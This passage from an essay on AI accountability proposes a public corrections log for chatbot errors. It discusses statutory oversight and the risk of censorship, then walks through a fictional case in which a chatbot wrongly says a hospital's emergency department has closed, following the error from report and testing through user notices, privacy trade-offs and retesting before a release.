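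AI developers would probably need government pressure to join a public corrections system, as newspapers did. The public might support such pressure. *AI users blame news sites for chatbot errors, urge regulators to act* (Hersey, 2025) reports a BBC study that found users of AI assistants want regulators to act on errors.

### A body created by statute

Only a law can compel a developer that refuses to take part. A draft of the Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the implications of Generative AI for Freedom of Expression* (2026), prepared for its member governments, suggests that independent observatories test AI systems continuously and publish what they find, and that regulators could suspend a product until the company has corrected it. Suspension might be right for a chatbot that keeps recommending lethal doses, but it is far too drastic for most factual errors. The draft also suggests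 public warnings, which suit those errors better.

A North Carolina bill would require developers to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general but sets out no procedure for individual complaints, according to *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026). Under such a law, officials might learn from patterns in these reports without the person who spotted an error getting an answer.

The greater danger is that a government uses the body to control what AI systems tell people. Evans and colleagues warned that, under their own proposal, political interests could capture the judges and turn a truthfulness standard into censorship and propaganda. *Fragmentation of press regulation* (Oxford University Press) explains that British critics similarly feared ministers might use the body that approves press regulators to force tighter rules on the press.

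A reader in an online discussion of *Truthful AI* suggested letting people choose among several competing judges. That would make capture harder, but each political camp could pick a judge that agreed with it. A better safeguard is to confine the statutory body to procedure. It could fine a developer for keeping no log, destroying records or refusing an audit, but not for a false answer. Denmark's press law works similarly. Officials could still harass a company by repeatedly auditing it on a topic they cared about. Auditing random samples would limit this, but no rule can make a statutory body safe from a government determined to abuse it.

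### One error from start to finish

Suppose a nurse at the fictional Northmere Hospital finds on 1 March 2027 that a chatbot has told a patient that the hospital's emergency department closed in January. The department is still open.

The nurse reports the answer through a form and attaches a link to the patient's chat, with the patient's permission. The software saves the answer, the time, the model version and the pages the model retrieved. It gives the nurse a case number and puts the case in the urgent queue, because the answer might lead someone having a heart attack to drive to a hospital further away.

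An organised group could try to overwhelm this queue with complaints, as supporters of Misan Harriman nearly overwhelmed IPSO. The developer's best defence is to treat a complaint as a reason to check a claim, never as a vote on it, so that ten thousand letters about one claim lead to one investigation. When the Australian Press Council (2026) began a trial of AI, it left every decision on a complaint to its staff and members, and a developer should do the same. A group that invents thousands of different claims is harder to deal with. Limits on automated senders would help, though honest complainants might then wait longer.

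A tester next tries to reproduce the error. She writes 20 prompts, some direct questions and some tasks, such as writing directions for a visitor who needs urgent care. She runs each prompt ten times with web search and ten times without, always in a new chat. The false claim appears in 62 of the 200 answers with search and in none of the 200 without, so the fault probably lies in what the software retrieves, not in the model's weights. She confirms this by reading the saved pages. Several are about a hospital of the same name in another country that did close its emergency department in January.

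If she hadn't been able to reproduce the error, the saved answer would still prove that it had occurred.

A reviewer who doesn't work on the product then decides whether the claim is false. He checks the hospital's website and phones its switchboard. The nurse doesn't have to prove anything, because the developer made the claim. By the evening the reviewer has recorded that the claim is false, and engineers have added a correction that the model receives whenever someone asks about Northmere Hospital.

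In the retest on 2 March, none of 200 new answers with search repeats the claim. This suggests a true rate below about 1.5%, though the limit is a little higher because repeated prompts aren't fully independent. But the tester asks 50 questions about the foreign hospital, and in eight answers the chatbot now wrongly describes its emergency department as open. The engineers add the town and country to the correction, and the new mistake disappears. A week later they give the two hospitals separate records in the search index.

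The tester tries 100 more pairs of hospitals that share a name and finds the same confusion in six. Each false claim gets its own log entry.

### What the log entry contains

On 9 March the entry looks like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and status | 0318, corrected |
| False claim | Northmere Hospital's emergency department has closed |
| What is true | It is open day and night |
| Evidence | Hospital's website; phone call on 1 March |
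| Type of error | Two organisations confused |
| Product | Chatbot with web search, model version 7.1 |
| Known dates | 14 January to 2 March 2027 |
| Frequency | 62 of 200 test answers |
| Cause | Search results about a hospital with the same name |
| Repair | Correction supplied from 1 March; index changed on 9 March |
| Latest test | 9 March: 0 of 200 false; 0 of 50 about the other hospital |
| Users notified | 4,020 accounts on 3 March |
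| Source of report | Member of the public |
| Related entries | Six other pairs of hospitals |

Developers could classify errors by type using one shared list of categories, so that researchers can compare their logs. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), from the BBC and the EBU, already has eight categories for accuracy alone, including invented facts, outdated information and confusion between organisations. Another covers claims that overstate a fact, as when Perplexity described surrogacy as banned in the Czech Republic, where the law neither permits nor prohibits it. One answer can belong to several categories.

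The developer should add to an entry but never overwrite it, or the log could become as unreliable as Grokipedia's. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes a similar record for research by AI agents. It would keep what the agents published separate from whether each claim still stands, and link each correction to later work that relied on the corrected claim.

An entry about a person is more difficult. If Google had published one for MacIsaac, anyone who searched for him might have found his name beside the words "sex offender". Repeating a false claim to deny it rarely backfires, but many readers of the entry would never have heard the accusation before. The person should therefore choose between a full entry, an entry without a name, and one that search engines can't find. The developer can still send a full correction to everyone who received the false answer.

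If the person chooses anonymity and the developer doesn't know who read the claim, as may happen with a search summary, some readers will go on believing it. This problem has no good solution, but the person who would suffer from the publicity should decide whether to be named.

Other AI systems may also retrieve the log and repeat the false claim in an entry instead of the correction. Clear labels in the data should reduce this risk, as they helped models in Gracia's test of EU laws.

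### Telling people who received the false answer

On 3 March the developer's software searches stored chats and finds the false claim in 4,310 answers, which belong to 4,020 accounts. Each of those users sees a notice in the chat where the claim appeared:

> An answer in this chat wrongly stated that Northmere Hospital's emergency department had closed. It is open day and night. Our system confused Northmere with another hospital of the same name. If you told anyone the department had closed, please let them know it is open. A member of the public reported the error.

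*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026) provides some evidence for putting the notice in the chat. In the study, 120 people talked to a friendly chatbot that made a false claim about food or sleep, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. The correction later came from the same chatbot, a web page or a second chatbot presented as an expert. All three reduced belief in the claim about equally. But people corrected by the first chatbot rated its trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.8 in the other two groups.

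This experiment was small, and every participant received the correction within minutes, so it can't show whether a notice lowers trust in a developer compared with silence, as the CBC's retraction did. Drew also got credit for catching its own mistake. In the Northmere case a nurse caught the error, and a notice that left this out would earn the developer undeserved trust. Sen and Lee also advise developers to build a social bond with users, because corrections from Drew worked better on people who felt closer to it. That is bad advice if the same bond makes false claims more persuasive, as they acknowledge earlier research suggests.

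The wording should be specific. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), respondents disliked general phrases such as "AI can make mistakes" and preferred advice they could act on. A notice about one hospital also won't tire users the way a permanent warning does.

The most serious objection to this system is that it requires searching private chats, where people ask about illnesses, affairs and crimes. The developer already stores these chats, and software can look for one claim without any employee reading them, which partly answers the objection. The notice should appear only inside the chat, because an email about a corrected answer on HIV tests could reveal the question to anyone who shares the inbox. Users should be able to opt out, and the developer shouldn't keep chats longer just to correct them. People who have deleted the chat, or who never had an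 account, will have to rely on the public log.

The reply doesn't deal with misuse. A tool that can find everyone who received a false answer about abortion law can also find everyone who asked about abortion, and a government could demand that list. A safer design would send the list of corrections to the app on each user's phone or computer, which would compare it with the chats stored there. If users agreed to be counted, the developer could then say how many notices people had seen, but not who had seen them. This wouldn't work for chats kept only on the developer's servers. For those, the developer could reasonably limit searches to errors that threaten someone's health, safety or reputation, and let an outside auditor inspect every search. Some users will still object, and for sensitive topics they may be right.

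### After the next model release

On 18 May the developer prepares to release a new model and reruns the tests from every log entry. The false claim about Northmere returns in three of 200 answers. The new model words its web searches differently, and one wording leaves out the country, so the software finds the wrong hospital again.

The developer delays the release for two days while engineers fix the search. A larger test then finds no false answers among 600. The log entry gets two more dated lines, one for the failure and one for the repair, and the nurse gets a message that the error came back in testing but didn't reach the public.
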